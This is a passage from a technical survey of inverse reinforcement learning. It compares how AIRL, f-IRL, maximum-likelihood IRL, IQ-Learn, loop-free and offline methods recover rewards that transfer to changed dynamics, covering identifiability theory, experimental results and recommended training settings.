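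The proof of the first theorem starts from the fact that two rewards that produce the same policy under deterministic dynamics differ by γΦ(s') − Φ(s). If both rewards are state-only, this difference can't depend on the action, so all the states the agent can reach in one step from s must have the same Φ. Two states are linked if some state can lead to either of them in one step. **Decomposability** means that chains of links connect every pair of states, so Φ is the same everywhere and the two rewards differ only by a constant.

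Gleave and Toyer explain that a grid in which every move goes to a neighbouring cell fails the condition. If the grid is coloured like a checkerboard, white cells lead only to black ones and vice versa, so no chain connects the colours. With γ = 0.9, adding 1 to the reward of every white cell and subtracting 1.11 from every black one doesn't change the agent's behaviour, because the agent alternates between colours and the next penalty, once discounted, cancels each bonus. In a new environment where the agent could stand still, however, it might stay on a white cell and collect the bonus forever. Adding a "stay" action to the training environment fixes this, because each cell then leads both to itself and to its neighbours.

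The fork fails the condition too. The demonstrator passes the fork once per trip and can't wait there, so the penalty for standing at the fork affects no decision. Setting g to 0 and h to −0.85 at the fork fits the demonstrations exactly as well as the true values, and an agent trained on that g would push at the wall forever without penalty. So splitting f into two networks isn't enough by itself. If the demonstrator could wait in every state, the condition would hold, and we could infer the penalty from how rarely they waited.

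Under these conditions AIRL recovers the true reward up to a constant, but the proof also assumes deterministic dynamics and training that reaches the global optimum, which nobody can guarantee. The constant can also affect the agent's behavior. If reaching the exit ends the episode, adding 2 to the reward for every step at the fork changes it from −1 to 1, which gives the agent a reason to stay.

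Decomposability is also hard to check on a real task. Fu and colleagues write that all their test environments satisfy it, but Gleave and Toyer say they could not determine whether standard benchmarks such as the MuJoCo tasks satisfy it.

### The transfer tests

Fu and colleagues first used problems with 16 states, four actions and randomly drawn transition matrices. Any action in state 0 earned a reward of 1, and all other actions earned 0. State-only AIRL recovered this reward up to a constant, while the version with a state-action reward learned a shaped one.

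They then ran two transfer tests on continuous control tasks. In one, a point moves through a small maze to a goal. It has to go left around a wall during training and right around it in the test. In the other, a four-legged "ant" learns to run forwards, and in the test its two front legs are shrunk and disabled. The scores are true returns averaged over five runs.

| Method | Maze with moved wall | Ant with two disabled legs |
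|---|---|---|
| GAN-GCL, state-action reward | −40.2 | −44.8 |
| GAN-GCL, state-only reward | −41.8 | −43.4 |
| AIRL, state-action reward | −31.2 | −41.4 |
| AIRL, state-only reward | −8.82 | 130.3 |
| GAIL, policy transferred unchanged | −29.9 | −58.8 |
| New policy trained on the true reward | −8.45 | 315.5 |

State-only AIRL almost matched the true reward in the maze. On the ant it reached only 41% of the true-reward score, though the new policy turned the ant to face forwards and made it crawl on its hind legs. The other methods produced no forward movement. Fu and colleagues describe the transferred behaviour as optimal or near-optimal, which fits the maze result better than the ant result.

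The most informative comparison is between the two versions of AIRL, since both train a new policy in the changed environment and differ only in the inputs to the reward. GAIL's policy was not retrained there, so its score of −58.8 shows that an imitation policy fails when the body changes, but is little evidence of how well GAIL's discriminator would work as a reward. The AIRL reward g was also linear in its inputs, and only the shaping term used a neural network, so g had little capacity to memorise a route.

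A test in *Does Latent Context Help?* (August 2026) supports the split form on a different kind of task, Arctic shipping. The test froze the learned rewards and used them to train new policies to reach destinations held out of training. It used proximal policy optimization (PPO), a common reinforcement learning method that changes the policy in small steps.

| Frozen reward | Held-out destinations reached |
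|---|---|
| State-only g from AIRL's split form | 80.9% |
| GAIL's discriminator | 61.7% |
| PEMIRL, which adds a hidden context variable | 59.2% |
| AIRL with a nonlinear reward | 59.1% |
| No reward, random actions | 8.9% |

GAIL's score is surprising because a perfectly converged discriminator gives the same reward everywhere. Training probably stopped well before that point. The score also varied widely, with a spread of 10.6 percentage points. The study concludes that transfer depends more on the form of the reward and on stable optimisation than on modelling hidden context. But new destinations are a milder change than new dynamics, so the study doesn't replicate the maze or ant experiments.

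### Objections to the state-only guarantee

Many real rewards depend on actions. The Pittsburgh taxi model penalized left turns, and rewards for robots penalize motor effort. A reward that depends only on the current state can't express either penalty directly, and restricting AIRL to such rewards halved its imitation score on the half-cheetah. The theorem that only state-only rewards transfer assumes that the true reward is state-only, so it doesn't imply that a dislike of left turns fails to carry over to another city. Sometimes one can add the relevant information to the state, for example by including the last motor command, but this requires knowing in advance which actions are penalized.

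All the states reachable from s must have the same Φ if the dynamics are deterministic, but if they are random, only the average of Φ over the next states has to be the same for every action. For example, if both actions lead to an icy or a dry patch with equal chance, the two patches count as linked, yet their Φ values can differ without affecting any choice. Fu and colleagues state their theorem for general dynamics but don't address this difference in their proof, and Gleave and Toyer prove only the deterministic version.

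The other problem is that f may be unable to fit the data. Suppose a careful step reaches a ledge 90% of the time and a hasty one 50%. The careful step has the larger advantage, but a state-only g with shaping gives every landing on the ledge the same score, whichever step led to it. Gleave and Toyer point out that there may then be no function of s and s' that equals the advantage.

Zhang, Zhou and Zhou (2024), in *On Reward Transferability in Adversarial Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, reply to critics who blame AIRL's poor transfer on decomposability. They replace decomposability with a condition on **P**, the matrix of transition probabilities between states under the optimal policy. In their analysis, the reward is identified up to a constant if and only if the rank of **P** − I is one less than the number of states. They then treat **P** as random, with no prior knowledge about which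 transitions are likely, and show that it almost always satisfies the condition when it is large. They conclude that AIRL's design is sound and that the poor transfer comes from the variance of the reinforcement learning algorithm inside it.

But the rank condition isn't sufficient. If there are two states, A and B, and the only possible move from each is to the other, the rows of **P** − I are (−1, 1) and (1, −1), so its rank is 1 and the condition holds. Yet the only available policy fits every reward, so the demonstrations can't show whether A is better than B. The checkerboard grid also passes the rank test if the agent can get from any cell to any other, even though the demonstrations don't reveal the bonus for white cells.

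The random matrices are also unlike most real tasks because they typically let an agent jump from any state to any other in one step, whereas a robot or a car can reach only nearby states. Zhang and colleagues extend the analysis to cases where a few obstacles are known, but most of the jumps are still possible in those cases.

Independently of the theorem, they recommend PPO while learning the reward, because it trains on fresh data from the current policy and so gives a more stable reward. They recommend soft actor-critic (SAC) for training the new policy in the changed environment, because it reuses old experience and needs fewer trials. They report that this combination improves transfer significantly.

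### How much the demonstrations determine

If the reward may depend on actions, even a perfect record of the demonstrator's policy leaves it open. Cao, Cohen and Szpruch (2021), in *Identifiability in inverse reinforcement learning*, describe exactly how much remains open for a soft-optimal demonstrator under known dynamics. Choose any function v(s). Then exactly one reward has v as its soft value function and produces the observed policy:

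r(s,a) = log π(a|s) + v(s) − γ Σ P(s'|s,a) v(s')

Setting v to zero gives log π, the reward that single-step AIRL converges to. The true reward also belongs to this family, but it can't be identified from the demonstrations alone. A problem with 16 states and four actions has 64 unknown rewards. The policy determines only 48 independent numbers, three per state, which leaves 16 free, one for each v(s).

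A second environment with the same reward can remove this freedom. It adds 16 unknown values, but the two policies together give 64 equations for 32 unknowns. Cao and colleagues prove that the reward is then determined up to a constant if the two environments differ enough. *Utilizing Prior Solutions for Reward Shaping and Composition in Entropy-Regularized Reinforcement Learning* (2022) expresses this condition in terms of shaping: identification fails if shaping the true reward with one potential in the first environment and another in the second gives the same wrong reward.

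The environments can differ in their discount factors instead of their dynamics. Suppose an action pays x now and y one step later, while the alternative pays nothing. A soft-optimal demonstrator's log-odds of choosing the action are x + γy. If the log-odds are 2.0 at γ = 0.9 and 1.2 at γ = 0.5, then y = 2 and x = 0.2. With discount factors of 0.9 and 0.89, the log-odds would be 2.0 and 1.98, which would still determine x and y. But estimating the second as 1.96 instead of 1.98 would change the answer to y = 4 and x = −1.6. Cao and colleagues warn about this sensitivity because real policies always come with estimation error. Rolland, Viano and colleagues (2022), in *Identifiability and generalizability from multiple experts in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, extend the analysis to three demonstrators and give an exact condition for when two discount factors are enough in a single environment.

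A deadline can take the place of a second environment in identifying the reward. As time runs out, the demonstrator cares less about distant consequences, so the change in behaviour separates immediate rewards from future ones. Cao and colleagues, extending work by Kim and colleagues, show that this determines a fixed reward up to a constant in some deterministic problems. This holds, for example, if the demonstrator can wait in the starting state, can reach every other state within d steps, and has a deadline at least d + 1 steps away. The learner must also know the reward at the deadline and the policy at each time step, which requires many recordings.

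Whether an ambiguity in the reward matters depends on what the reward will be used for. *Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning* (Skalse, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues, 2022) compares the changes to a reward that a data source can't detect with the changes that a later task can tolerate. As a reward, log π is good enough for retraining a policy in the original environment, but not for an agent at the blocked fork.

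### Choosing where the demonstrator performs

Different environments can reveal different parts of the reward, so a researcher can choose which ones to use. Amin and Singh (2016), in *Towards Resolving Unidentifiability in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, showed that a learner free to set any dynamics can recover the reward as fully as theory allows with a logarithmic number of experiments. When the learner must choose from a fixed set of environments, picking the most informative one at each step is nearly optimal.

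Villin and colleagues developed this idea for noisy demonstrations and a reward with linear features. Their learner first cycles through all the available dynamics to get a rough estimate of the reward. It then estimates how strongly the optimal policy in each environment would respond to changes in the still-uncertain parts of the reward, and selects the environment with the largest response for the next demonstration. If the policy in an environment wouldn't respond at all, no number of demonstrations there would help the learner estimate those parts.

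The worst shortfall across the available dynamics provably falls roughly in inverse proportion to the number of demonstrations. The number of environments affects only the length of the first phase. For dynamics outside the set, an error remains that no amount of data from the set can remove.

In one experiment the learner could choose among 100 small mazes with the same three goals. Active selection without the first phase did as well with 20 demonstrations as cycling through the mazes did with 100. The learner often chose mazes where all the goals were walled off. The demonstrator wandered at random in these mazes, which showed that all the reachable cells had equal reward.

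In another experiment, Villin and colleagues used random problems with 20 states, five actions and ten available dynamics. The ten dynamics were either all about equally different from one another or a mixture of similar and isolated ones. After 100 demonstrations, they measured the worst shortfall over 1,000 new dynamics. The table below shows the shortfalls for both cases, multiplied by 100.

| Method | Equally different | Mixed |
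|---|---|---|
| Active selection only | 2.86 | 12.63 |
| Cycling first, then active selection | 2.93 | 13.63 |
| Cycling throughout | 3.15 | 19.59 |
| Behavioural cloning, one environment | 15.05 | 20.01 |
| Reward learned in one environment | 18.18 | 24.36 |

In the first column, nearly all the improvement comes from using several environments, and actively selecting them adds little. Active selection matters more when many of the environments are redundant. In the last two rows, the reward learned from a single environment transferred worse than a plain copy of the behaviour.

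These experiments used small tabular environments and demonstrators that followed the assumed soft-optimal model exactly. The learner must also be able to change the environment easily, which is realistic for a robotics lab that can alter the friction of a surface or the mass of an object, but not for someone who has only a fixed archive of taxi trips.

### Pooling many demonstrators

A dataset may instead contain many people with different preferences in the same environment. When a train line closes, for example, each commuter chooses a new route based on their own preferences for speed, cost and crowding, and few have tried all the alternatives. Tran, Wan and colleagues (2026), in *Scalable Multi-Task Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, fill the gaps in one person's record with data from others.

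They assume that a small number, k, of shared patterns can describe everyone's choices. Their method works in three steps.

1. **Fit the choices.** Learn the k patterns and each person's weights on them together, from the recorded actions of everybody.
2. **Convert the patterns.** Turn each pattern into a reward with a calculation based on the formula of Cao and colleagues. This is the expensive step, and it runs k times rather than once per person.
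3. **Recombine.** Add up the k rewards using each person's weights.

One person can skip a state entirely as long as the people who do visit it differ enough in their preferences. To test this, the researchers deleted data from the people who contributed most to one pattern in selected states. Errors grew mainly in that pattern, and deleting the same amount of other data did less harm.

With 128 people and 500 recorded decisions from each, the experiment compared each person's learned and true rewards in states that person had never visited but others had. The baseline, GenPQR, fits each person separately.

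| Task | Correlation, pooled | Correlation, separate |
|---|---|---|
| Highway driving | 0.88 | 0.74 |
| Four-room navigation | 0.53 | 0.39 |
| Recommender system | 0.78 | 0.18 |

The pooled method was about 13 times faster than the baseline on the highway task, 6 times faster in the four rooms and 4 times faster on the recommender. Its running time grew as the number of people to the power 0.21, so it took about 1.8 times as long with 16 times as many people.

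The transfer test used only the simulated recommender. Tran, Wan and colleagues made each user's favourite genre harder to find, which pushed users towards items they had rarely chosen. The return of the separately fitted rewards fell by 17.6 points for every additional 10 percentage points of time spent in unfamiliar states. The return of the pooled rewards showed no clear change (estimate +2.6 points, confidence interval −3.2 to 8.3).

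Pooling doesn't resolve the ambiguity in v(s), since everyone acts under the same dynamics. The researchers resolve it by assuming that, in every state, a known weighted average of the rewards for the available actions equals a known number, for example because doing nothing has a reward of zero. The correlations above measure agreement with true rewards adjusted to satisfy the same assumption. If the assumption is wrong for real commuters, adding data from more commuters won't correct it. All three tasks were simulations, and the researchers name validation on real behaviour as an open problem.

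## Methods that drop the adversarial reward or the repeated policy training

In AIRL, the discriminator learns to correct the current policy's mistakes, so its reward changes whenever the policy does. This makes training fragile. Ni and colleagues found that Ghasemipour and colleagues' variant of AIRL worked on three locomotion tasks only when observations were normalised, and on a fourth only when they were not. AIRL also needs new data from the current policy for every update, which is hard to collect on a real robot.

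Hoshino, Ota and colleagues (2021) reduce the second problem in *OPIRL* while keeping AIRL's split discriminator. They store past steps in a replay buffer, train the discriminator to tell demonstrations from the buffer's contents, and correct the policy's objective for the difference between the buffer and the current policy. They report needing far fewer interactions, but the reward still comes from a classifier trained against a changing policy. The four methods below make larger changes to the procedure.

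### f-IRL: matching the states the demonstrator visits

Ni and colleagues keep the reward r(s) in its own network and calculate how changing it would alter the states that a soft-optimal policy visits. Their objective is a divergence between the demonstrator's state distribution ρ_E(s) and the policy's, ρ_θ(s). It can be either direction of the KL divergence, the Jensen–Shannon divergence, or another member of the family of f-divergences. For trajectories of T steps and an entropy weight α, the gradient is

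∇L = (1/αT) · cov( Σ h(ρ_E(sₜ)/ρ_θ(sₜ)), Σ ∇r(sₜ) )

The covariance is over the policy's trajectories, and h is a decreasing function whose form depends on the choice of divergence. For the forward KL divergence, h(u) = −u. A gradient descent step raises the reward along trajectories that pass through many states the policy visits too rarely.

In the hospital example, each of the three routes can be treated as an end state with its own reward. If the policy starts with equal shares and the demonstrator's shares are 70%, 20% and 10%, the ratios are 2.1, 0.6 and 0.3. The forward KL step then changes the rewards by +0.37, −0.13 and −0.23 times the step size. These are the demonstrator's shares minus the policy's, exactly as in the maximum-entropy gradient. On longer trajectories the two gradients differ, although both are zero once the state frequencies match.

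Each round has three steps.

1. **Improve the policy.** Train it on the current reward with soft actor-critic (SAC), starting from the previous round's policy. Ni and colleagues used ten episodes per round.
2. **Estimate the ratio.** Train a classifier D(s) to tell the demonstrator's states from the policy's, and use D/(1 − D) as the ratio.
3. **Update the reward.** Compute the covariance over sampled trajectories and take a gradient step.

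The classifier only measures the mismatch, and the reward remains a fixed function of the state when the policy changes. The method still needs an environment to act in and a nearly soft-optimal policy. Its derivation assumes the path model's trajectory distribution, so the gradient is not exact when outcomes are random. On the harder tasks, Ni and colleagues mixed demonstrations into the covariance to speed up learning, which biases the gradient until the policy matches the demonstrator.

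They tested the method with one demonstration per task. The table gives true returns as a fraction of the demonstrator's, first for the policy trained along with the reward and then for a new policy in a retraining test.

| Method and policy | Hopper | Walker | Half-cheetah | Ant |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| f-IRL (forward KL), its own policy | 0.93 | 0.90 | 0.94 | 0.82 |
| Maximum entropy, its own policy | 0.93 | 0.88 | 0.95 | 0.54 |
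| AIRL, its own policy | 0.01 | 0.00 | 0.19 | 0.00 |
| f-IRL (average of three divergences), new policy | 0.93 | 0.88 | 1.02 | 0.82 |
| Maximum entropy, new policy | 0.93 | 0.92 | 0.96 | 0.79 |
| AIRL, new policy | – | – | −0.03 | – |

Both f-IRL and plain maximum entropy passed the retraining test. The maximum-entropy baseline used the ordinary gradient with the same warm-started policy, so most of the advantage over AIRL seems to come from training a separate reward, and little from the choice of divergence. f-IRL and the baseline differed most clearly on the ant, where the baseline's results varied greatly across its three runs.

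AIRL scored near zero even though Ni and colleagues tuned it separately for each task. They had replaced TRPO with SAC, whereas Fu and colleagues got good results on the half-cheetah and the ant with TRPO and 50 demonstrations. AIRL can therefore work, but the scores show how sensitive it is to its training set-up.

In the transfer test with the disabled ant, f-IRL scored 141.1 and maximum-entropy IRL 145.5, compared with 315.5 for the true reward. Ni and colleagues couldn't reproduce AIRL's published score of 130.3, so they quoted it. They also report 232.5 for f-IRL, but this is the best single run with up to 50 demonstrations, so it isn't comparable with the averages.

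f-IRL can work without demonstrations if a designer specifies the desired state distribution directly, for example as a bell curve around a goal.

### Maximum likelihood with one policy step per reward step

Zeng, Garcia and colleagues (2022), in *Maximum-Likelihood Inverse Reinforcement Learning with Finite-Time Guarantees*, choose the reward that makes the demonstrator's actions most probable:

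L(θ) = E_demo[Σ γᵗ log π_θ(aₜ|sₜ)]

where π_θ is the soft-optimal policy for the reward r_θ. The gradient is the maximum causal entropy gradient, the discounted sum of ∇r over the demonstrations minus the same sum over the trajectories of π_θ. For linear rewards, Zeng and colleagues prove that maximising this likelihood and maximising causal entropy are dual forms of one problem.

Exact maximum-entropy methods solve for the policy in full after each change to the reward. Zeng and colleagues improve it only once, much as Guided Cost Learning and AIRL do, and prove that the alternation converges. Each round runs as follows:

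1. Compute the soft Q-function of the current policy under the current reward, and set the new policy proportional to exp(Q).
2. Draw one demonstration and one trajectory from the new policy.
3. Move θ along the difference between their discounted sums of ∇r.

The sampled trajectory comes from a policy that isn't yet soft-optimal, and no importance weight corrects for this. The method works if the policy catches up faster than the reward moves. Let eₖ be the largest error in Q in round k, and let C bound how quickly the optimal Q changes with θ. Then

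eₖ ≤ γ·eₖ₋₁ + 2C·‖θₖ − θₖ₋₁‖

Each policy step shrinks the old error by a factor of γ, and each reward step adds new error. If every reward step has length Δ, the error settles at no more than 2CΔ/(1 − γ), or 200CΔ for γ = 0.99. Small reward steps therefore keep the policy's error small.

Zeng and colleagues prove that, with a step size proportional to 1/√K over K rounds, the average policy error and the average squared gradient both shrink in proportion to 1/√K, so reducing them to a tenth takes about a hundred times as many rounds. The theorem assumes that the reward network is smooth and that the environment settles into a steady pattern under every policy. It guarantees only a small gradient, which means the global optimum for a linear reward but might mean a poor solution for a neural network. *Understanding Inverse Reinforcement Learning under Overparameterization* (2025) extends the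 analysis to global optimality for neural rewards if the network is wide enough. The experiments replace the exact policy step with a few SAC updates, so the theorem doesn't strictly cover them.

With one demonstration per task, the better of its two versions (state-only and state-action) beat f-IRL by between 1% and 9% on each of five locomotion tasks. The comparison omits AIRL because Zeng and colleagues, too, could not get it to perform well.

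They also ran two transfer tests with the ant. In the first, they learned a reward from the healthy ant and used it to train a new policy for the disabled ant. In the second, they gave the learner the healthy ant's demonstrations but let it act only with the disabled body.

| Test | IQ-Learn | AIRL | f-IRL | Maximum likelihood, state-only | True reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Learned reward transferred | −1.0 | 130.3 | 156.5 | 187.7 | 320.2 |
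| Demonstrations transferred | −11.8 | −5.4 | 188.9 | 221.5 | 320.2 |

The transferred reward reached 59% of the true reward's score. AIRL's score in the first row matches the figure Fu and colleagues published, so the comparison is again between different implementations.

### IQ-Learn: one function for both policy and reward

The soft Bellman equations give V and the soft-optimal policy directly from Q. Rearranged, they also give the reward:

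r(s,a) = Q(s,a) − γ Σ P(s'|s,a) V(s')

Garg, Chakraborty and colleagues (2021), in *IQ-Learn*, therefore learn only Q. In the maximum-entropy objective, the best achievable reward plus entropy is simply V at the starting state, so the search for a policy disappears and the learner maximises

E_demo[φ(Q(s,a) − γ E V(s'))] − (1 − γ) E[V(s₀)]

The first term raises the implied reward of the demonstrator's steps, and the second limits the value any policy can achieve. The function φ(x) = x − x²/4α penalises large rewards. The objective is concave in Q, so it has no poor local maxima when Q is stored as a table. With a few discrete actions, training needs no separate policy. With continuous actions, V is hard to compute, so a policy network trained by SAC approximates it.

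For recorded data, Garg and colleagues use the fact that (1 − γ)V(s₀) equals, on average, V(s) − γV(s') along the trajectories of any policy, including the demonstrator's. Substituting this gives

E_demo[Q(s,a) − V(s)] − (1/4α) E_demo[(Q(s,a) − γV(s'))²]

Since Q − V is log π, the first term is the log-probability of the recorded actions. The dynamics enter only through the penalty, and without it the offline method would be behavioural cloning.

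The penalty also resolves the ambiguity that Cao and colleagues described, which arises because adding any number b(s) to all the Q-values in a state leaves the policy unchanged. It does this by favoring Q-values that keep squared rewards small on the recorded transitions. This choice is a convention that depends on which states the actions led to during training.

Even a perfect Q gives a misleading reward when the dynamics change. In the earlier example of the fork with two passages, with γ = 0.9, the correct values before the wall goes up are Q(fork, left) = −1.9 and V(fork) = −1.85. Once the wall blocks the left passage, an agent that goes left stays at the fork. The reward for this step, computed from Q and the new next state, is −1.9 + 0.9 × 1.85 ≈ −0.24, although the true reward is −1. Pushing at the wall forever then gives a return of about −2.4, while turning right gives −4.8, so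 the agent never turns. This happens because Q(fork, left) still includes the value of the left passage, but V(s') is now the value of the fork.

Garg and colleagues acknowledge that their rewards depend on the dynamics and can't simply be transferred. They suggest fitting a separate reward model to the trained Q-function. Averaging over the original next states would give −1 at the fork, but it wouldn't determine b(s). Zeng and colleagues add that a Q-network satisfies the soft Bellman equation only approximately, which makes the computed reward even less accurate.

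IQ-Learn imitated demonstrators very well in Garg and colleagues' tests. With one demonstration, it scored 5,227 on a simulated humanoid, compared with 5,313 for the demonstrator and 233 for GAIL. Zeng and colleagues found its training unstable and could not match the published scores on two of five tasks. Garg and colleagues also report a correlation of 0.99 between learned and true rewards on the hopper, but the score of −1.0 on the disabled ant suggests that close agreement in one environment is weak evidence of agreement in another.

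### Loop-free IRL: values first, reward last

*Loop-Free Inverse Reinforcement Learning via Sequential Value Recovery with Q-Score Matching* (Chen, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) removes the alternation between reward and policy updates. The method starts by training a diffusion policy, a generative model that imitates the demonstrator by turning random noise into an action through many small corrections. The network learns the gradient of log π_E(a|s) with respect to the action, which is the direction in which an action becomes more typical of the demonstrator. Because log π_E = Q − V and V doesn't depend on the action, this is also the gradient of Q.

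For example, if a driver's steering angle a in some state is normally distributed with a mean of 10 degrees and a standard deviation of 2, the gradient of the log density at 12 degrees is −(12 − 10)/2² = −0.5. Matching this gradient at every angle gives Q = −(a − 10)²/8 plus an unknown constant for that state.

The procedure has three stages, and each runs once.

1. **Recover Q and V.** Fit a Q-network to the diffusion policy's gradients, with an extra term that keeps recorded actions above slightly altered ones by a set margin. Then fit V to Q, using actions from a reference policy, such as one that acts uniformly at random.
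2. **Find the offset.** Fit b(s), the part of Q that the action gradients can't reveal. The objective favours small implied rewards Q − γV(s') and small offsets, and sets Q to zero in states where the task has ended.
3. **Extract the reward.** Train a reward network on the values of Q(s,a) − γV(s') from the recorded transitions.

The final states give some information about the offset, but elsewhere stage 2 relies on the same kind of convention as IQ-Learn. Both methods also square a quantity that contains a single sampled next state. *A Lecture Note on Offline RL and IRL, Part II* explains why this is a problem when outcomes are random. Suppose Q is 0 and an action leads with equal chance to a state worth 2 or −2. The average implied reward is 0, yet with γ = 0.9 each sample adds 1.8² = 3.24 to the penalty, so the fit changes to reduce a penalty that comes only from chance.

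Chen and colleagues ran retraining tests on three simulated mazes, with 2,000 demonstrations for each. At the default settings, new policies reached the goal in 98% of attempts in the smallest maze, 39% in the medium one and 31% in the largest. The correlation between learned and true rewards in the largest maze was 0.84, so a high correlation doesn't guarantee a usable reward. However, the low success rate there may be partly because any policy is hard to train in that maze. Halving or doubling the stage 1 margin cut success in the smallest maze to about 60%.

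In the kitchen task, a robot arm must complete four subtasks, and the learner had only 19 demonstrations. The learned reward had a correlation of 0.67 with the true one, the highest of the nine methods tested, compared with 0.63 for maximum likelihood, 0.44 for AIRL and 0.34 for IQ-Learn. Training took 1.9 hours, including the diffusion policy, compared with 3.3 hours for the fastest competitor and 18.4 for maximum likelihood. Chen and colleagues report that policies trained on their rewards performed best or near-best in most settings. All these tests kept the original dynamics.

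### Learning from recordings alone

Islam (2026) argues in *Offline Apprenticeship Learning for Human-Centric Environments* that trial and error may be unethical or dangerous in a classroom or an intensive care unit. In such settings, the learner has a fixed set of recordings and can't run a sampler to see what the current reward would lead to. IQ-Learn and loop-free IRL avoid the sampler by working with values on recorded transitions. Loop-free IRL also needs recordings from the reference policy, so someone must have already run that policy.

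*When Demonstrations Meet Generative World Models* (Zeng, Li and colleagues, 2023) replaces the environment with a learned model. The method first estimates the transition probabilities P̂ from recorded transitions, which can come from people or programs other than the demonstrator. It then alternates policy and reward steps as in the 2022 method, but inside the model. Model errors accumulate over a simulated trajectory. If each step has a 1% chance of going wrong, 63% of simulated trajectories contain a mistake within 100 steps. A policy trained in the model may also learn to reach states where the model's errors lead to higher reward.

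To discourage this, the policy maximises r(s,a) + U(s,a) plus entropy, where U is a penalty that grows with the model's uncertainty. A common way to measure the uncertainty is to train several models and see how much their predictions differ.

Zeng and colleagues prove that replacing the real environment with the model changes the likelihood objective by at most

γC/(1 − γ) · E_demo[ Σ |P(s'|s,a) − P̂(s'|s,a)| ]

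where C is a constant that bounds the values. The average covers only the state-action pairs the demonstrator visits, so the recordings don't have to cover the whole environment. At γ = 0.99 the multiplier is 99C, and halving the model error takes about four times as many transitions.

This guarantee concerns how well the reward explains the demonstrations, and it does little to ensure that the reward is accurate in situations they don't cover. The penalty may even make the reward less accurate there. Suppose the demonstrator avoids a dangerous ward corridor that appears in no recording. The penalty already keeps the model's policy out of the corridor, so the gradient never lowers the reward there. A new policy trained on that reward without the penalty might enter the corridor.

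Methods without a world model have a similar weakness, because V(s) includes the values of actions that nobody recorded. If two actions are both worth 0, V is log 2 ≈ 0.69. If the network wrongly estimates the unrecorded one at 5, V becomes 5.01, and the Bellman equation passes the error back to earlier states, reduced only by a factor of γ at each step. *BiCQL-ML* (2025) counters this with conservative Q-learning, which lowers the values of actions missing from the data, and it doesn't train an explicit policy. *Distributional Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2025) also works offline, but it learns a distribution of rewards for each step instead of a single number, which helps when the demonstrator cares about risk.

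Evidence on how well offline methods recover rewards is mixed. Zeng and colleagues report that their method beat earlier offline methods by a large margin on simulated robots, especially with few demonstrations. But in Chen and colleagues' comparison of nine methods, that method's average correlation with the true reward was 0.47, the lowest of all.

Islam ran one of the few live tests, using a tutoring system for probability. A policy learned from a small set of student recordings let students choose how to work on each problem and intervened only when their choice differed from its own. Students using it did significantly better on the post-test than students whose problem formats followed an expert-designed scheme without adaptive guidance. After adjusting for pre-test scores, they also did better than students with a policy trained by conventional offline reinforcement learning on far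 more data. This is good evidence that the policy helps students learn, but the experiment didn't test a learned reward separately.

### The methods compared

The last column describes evidence from retraining and transfer tests, where it exists.

| Method | Acts in the environment while learning | Knowledge of dynamics | Policy training inside the loop | Reusable reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Exact maximum causal entropy | No | Full table | Complete planning for every reward update | Yes, within the limits of what the demonstrations determine |
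| Guided Cost Learning | Yes | None for the reward; local models for the policy | One limited step | Worked for dishes, mostly failed for pouring |
| GAIL | Yes | None | One step | No |
| AIRL, split form | Yes | None | One step | Yes, when training succeeds |
| OPIRL | Yes, but less | None | Steps on stored data | Yes, according to its authors' transfer tests |
| f-IRL | Yes | None | Short run from the previous policy | Yes, state-only |
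| Maximum likelihood | Yes | None | One step, or a few SAC updates | Yes; best transfer with a state-only reward |
| IQ-Learn | Optional | None, but the reward needs next states | None for discrete actions | Not under changed dynamics |
| Offline maximum likelihood | No | Model learned from recordings | One cautious step inside the model | Only where the recordings give good coverage |
| Loop-free IRL | No, but needs reference recordings | None | None | Yes in small mazes; untested under changed dynamics |

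## Training settings, signs of failure and tests of the reward

Adversarial methods have worked well for some researchers and failed for others, and training settings explain much of the difference. Orsini, Raichuk and colleagues (2021), in *What Matters for Adversarial Imitation Learning?*, trained over 500,000 agents to measure the effect of more than 50 settings. They used five locomotion tasks and five tasks for a simulated five-fingered hand, such as opening a door. They drew the settings at random, so a comparison of two optimisers, for example, covers many combinations of everything else. Picking the best value of each setting gave this configuration:

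| Setting | Best value |
|---|---|
| Discriminator input | State and action |
| Discriminator network | One hidden layer of 64 units |
| Policy optimiser | SAC, learning rate 3 × 10⁻⁴, discount factor 0.97 |
| Discriminator updates per policy update | 1 |
| Discriminator learning rate | 3 × 10⁻⁵, or 10⁻⁶ with no regulariser |
| Regulariser | Spectral normalisation |
| Policy's reward | log D − log(1 − D), as in AIRL |
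| Episode ends | Absorbing state |

The scores behind this table are the true returns of policies trained alongside the discriminator. Orsini and colleagues did not train new policies on the learned rewards, so the table's settings are for imitation. Learning a reusable reward requires changing several of them. In *A Pragmatic Look at Deep Imitation Learning*, Arulkumaran and Ogawa Lillrank (2021) automatically tuned a range of methods in one set-up, and they mainly recommend considering non-adversarial methods.

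### Demonstrations

A few demonstrations can be enough for imitation. Kostrikov, Agrawal and colleagues (2018) note in *Discriminator-Actor-Critic* that GAIL can learn most simulated locomotion tasks from four trajectories with 200 recorded steps in total. Researchers usually keep only every twentieth step to make the task harder. With complete trajectories, behavioural cloning does about as well as GAIL. Orsini and colleagues always used 11 trajectories, so their study doesn't show how many to collect.

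More demonstrations don't help if they all cover the same situations. One task in *DERAIL* (Freire, Gleave and colleagues, 2020), a set of small diagnostic environments, is a tree with two levels of forks. The demonstrator starts at the top and always walks to the best leaf, which is on the right. The learner starts on the left branch and can reach only two leaves. The demonstrator never visited either, so the learner can't tell which is better, however many of these demonstrations it gets.

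The source of the demonstrations matters too. On the door task, the top tenth of configurations reached at least 72% of the demonstrator's score when the demonstrator was a trained program, but only 25% when it was a person. People pause to think and stop when they think the job is done, whereas the simulated agent's episodes always lasted 200 steps. The agent may therefore be unable to match human demonstrations exactly. Smaller discriminators and stronger regularisation worked better with human data, and GAIL's reward worked better than AIRL's. Orsini and colleagues had human data for only two tasks, but they warn that methods tuned on synthetic demonstrations may do poorly on human ones.

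### Inputs

Giving the discriminator actions as well as states helped slightly with synthetic demonstrations but hurt with human ones, perhaps because the policy had to make similar movements at a different speed. A state-only reward therefore reduced performance little on most of these tasks, although Fu and colleagues had seen a large drop on the half-cheetah. If the reward has to work under new dynamics, the drop is usually worth accepting.

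Orsini and colleagues found that, for imitation, the shaping term in AIRL's discriminator made little difference and including log π(a|s) made results significantly worse. But they acknowledge that Fu and colleagues introduced both to recover a transferable reward, so a project that needs the reward should keep them.

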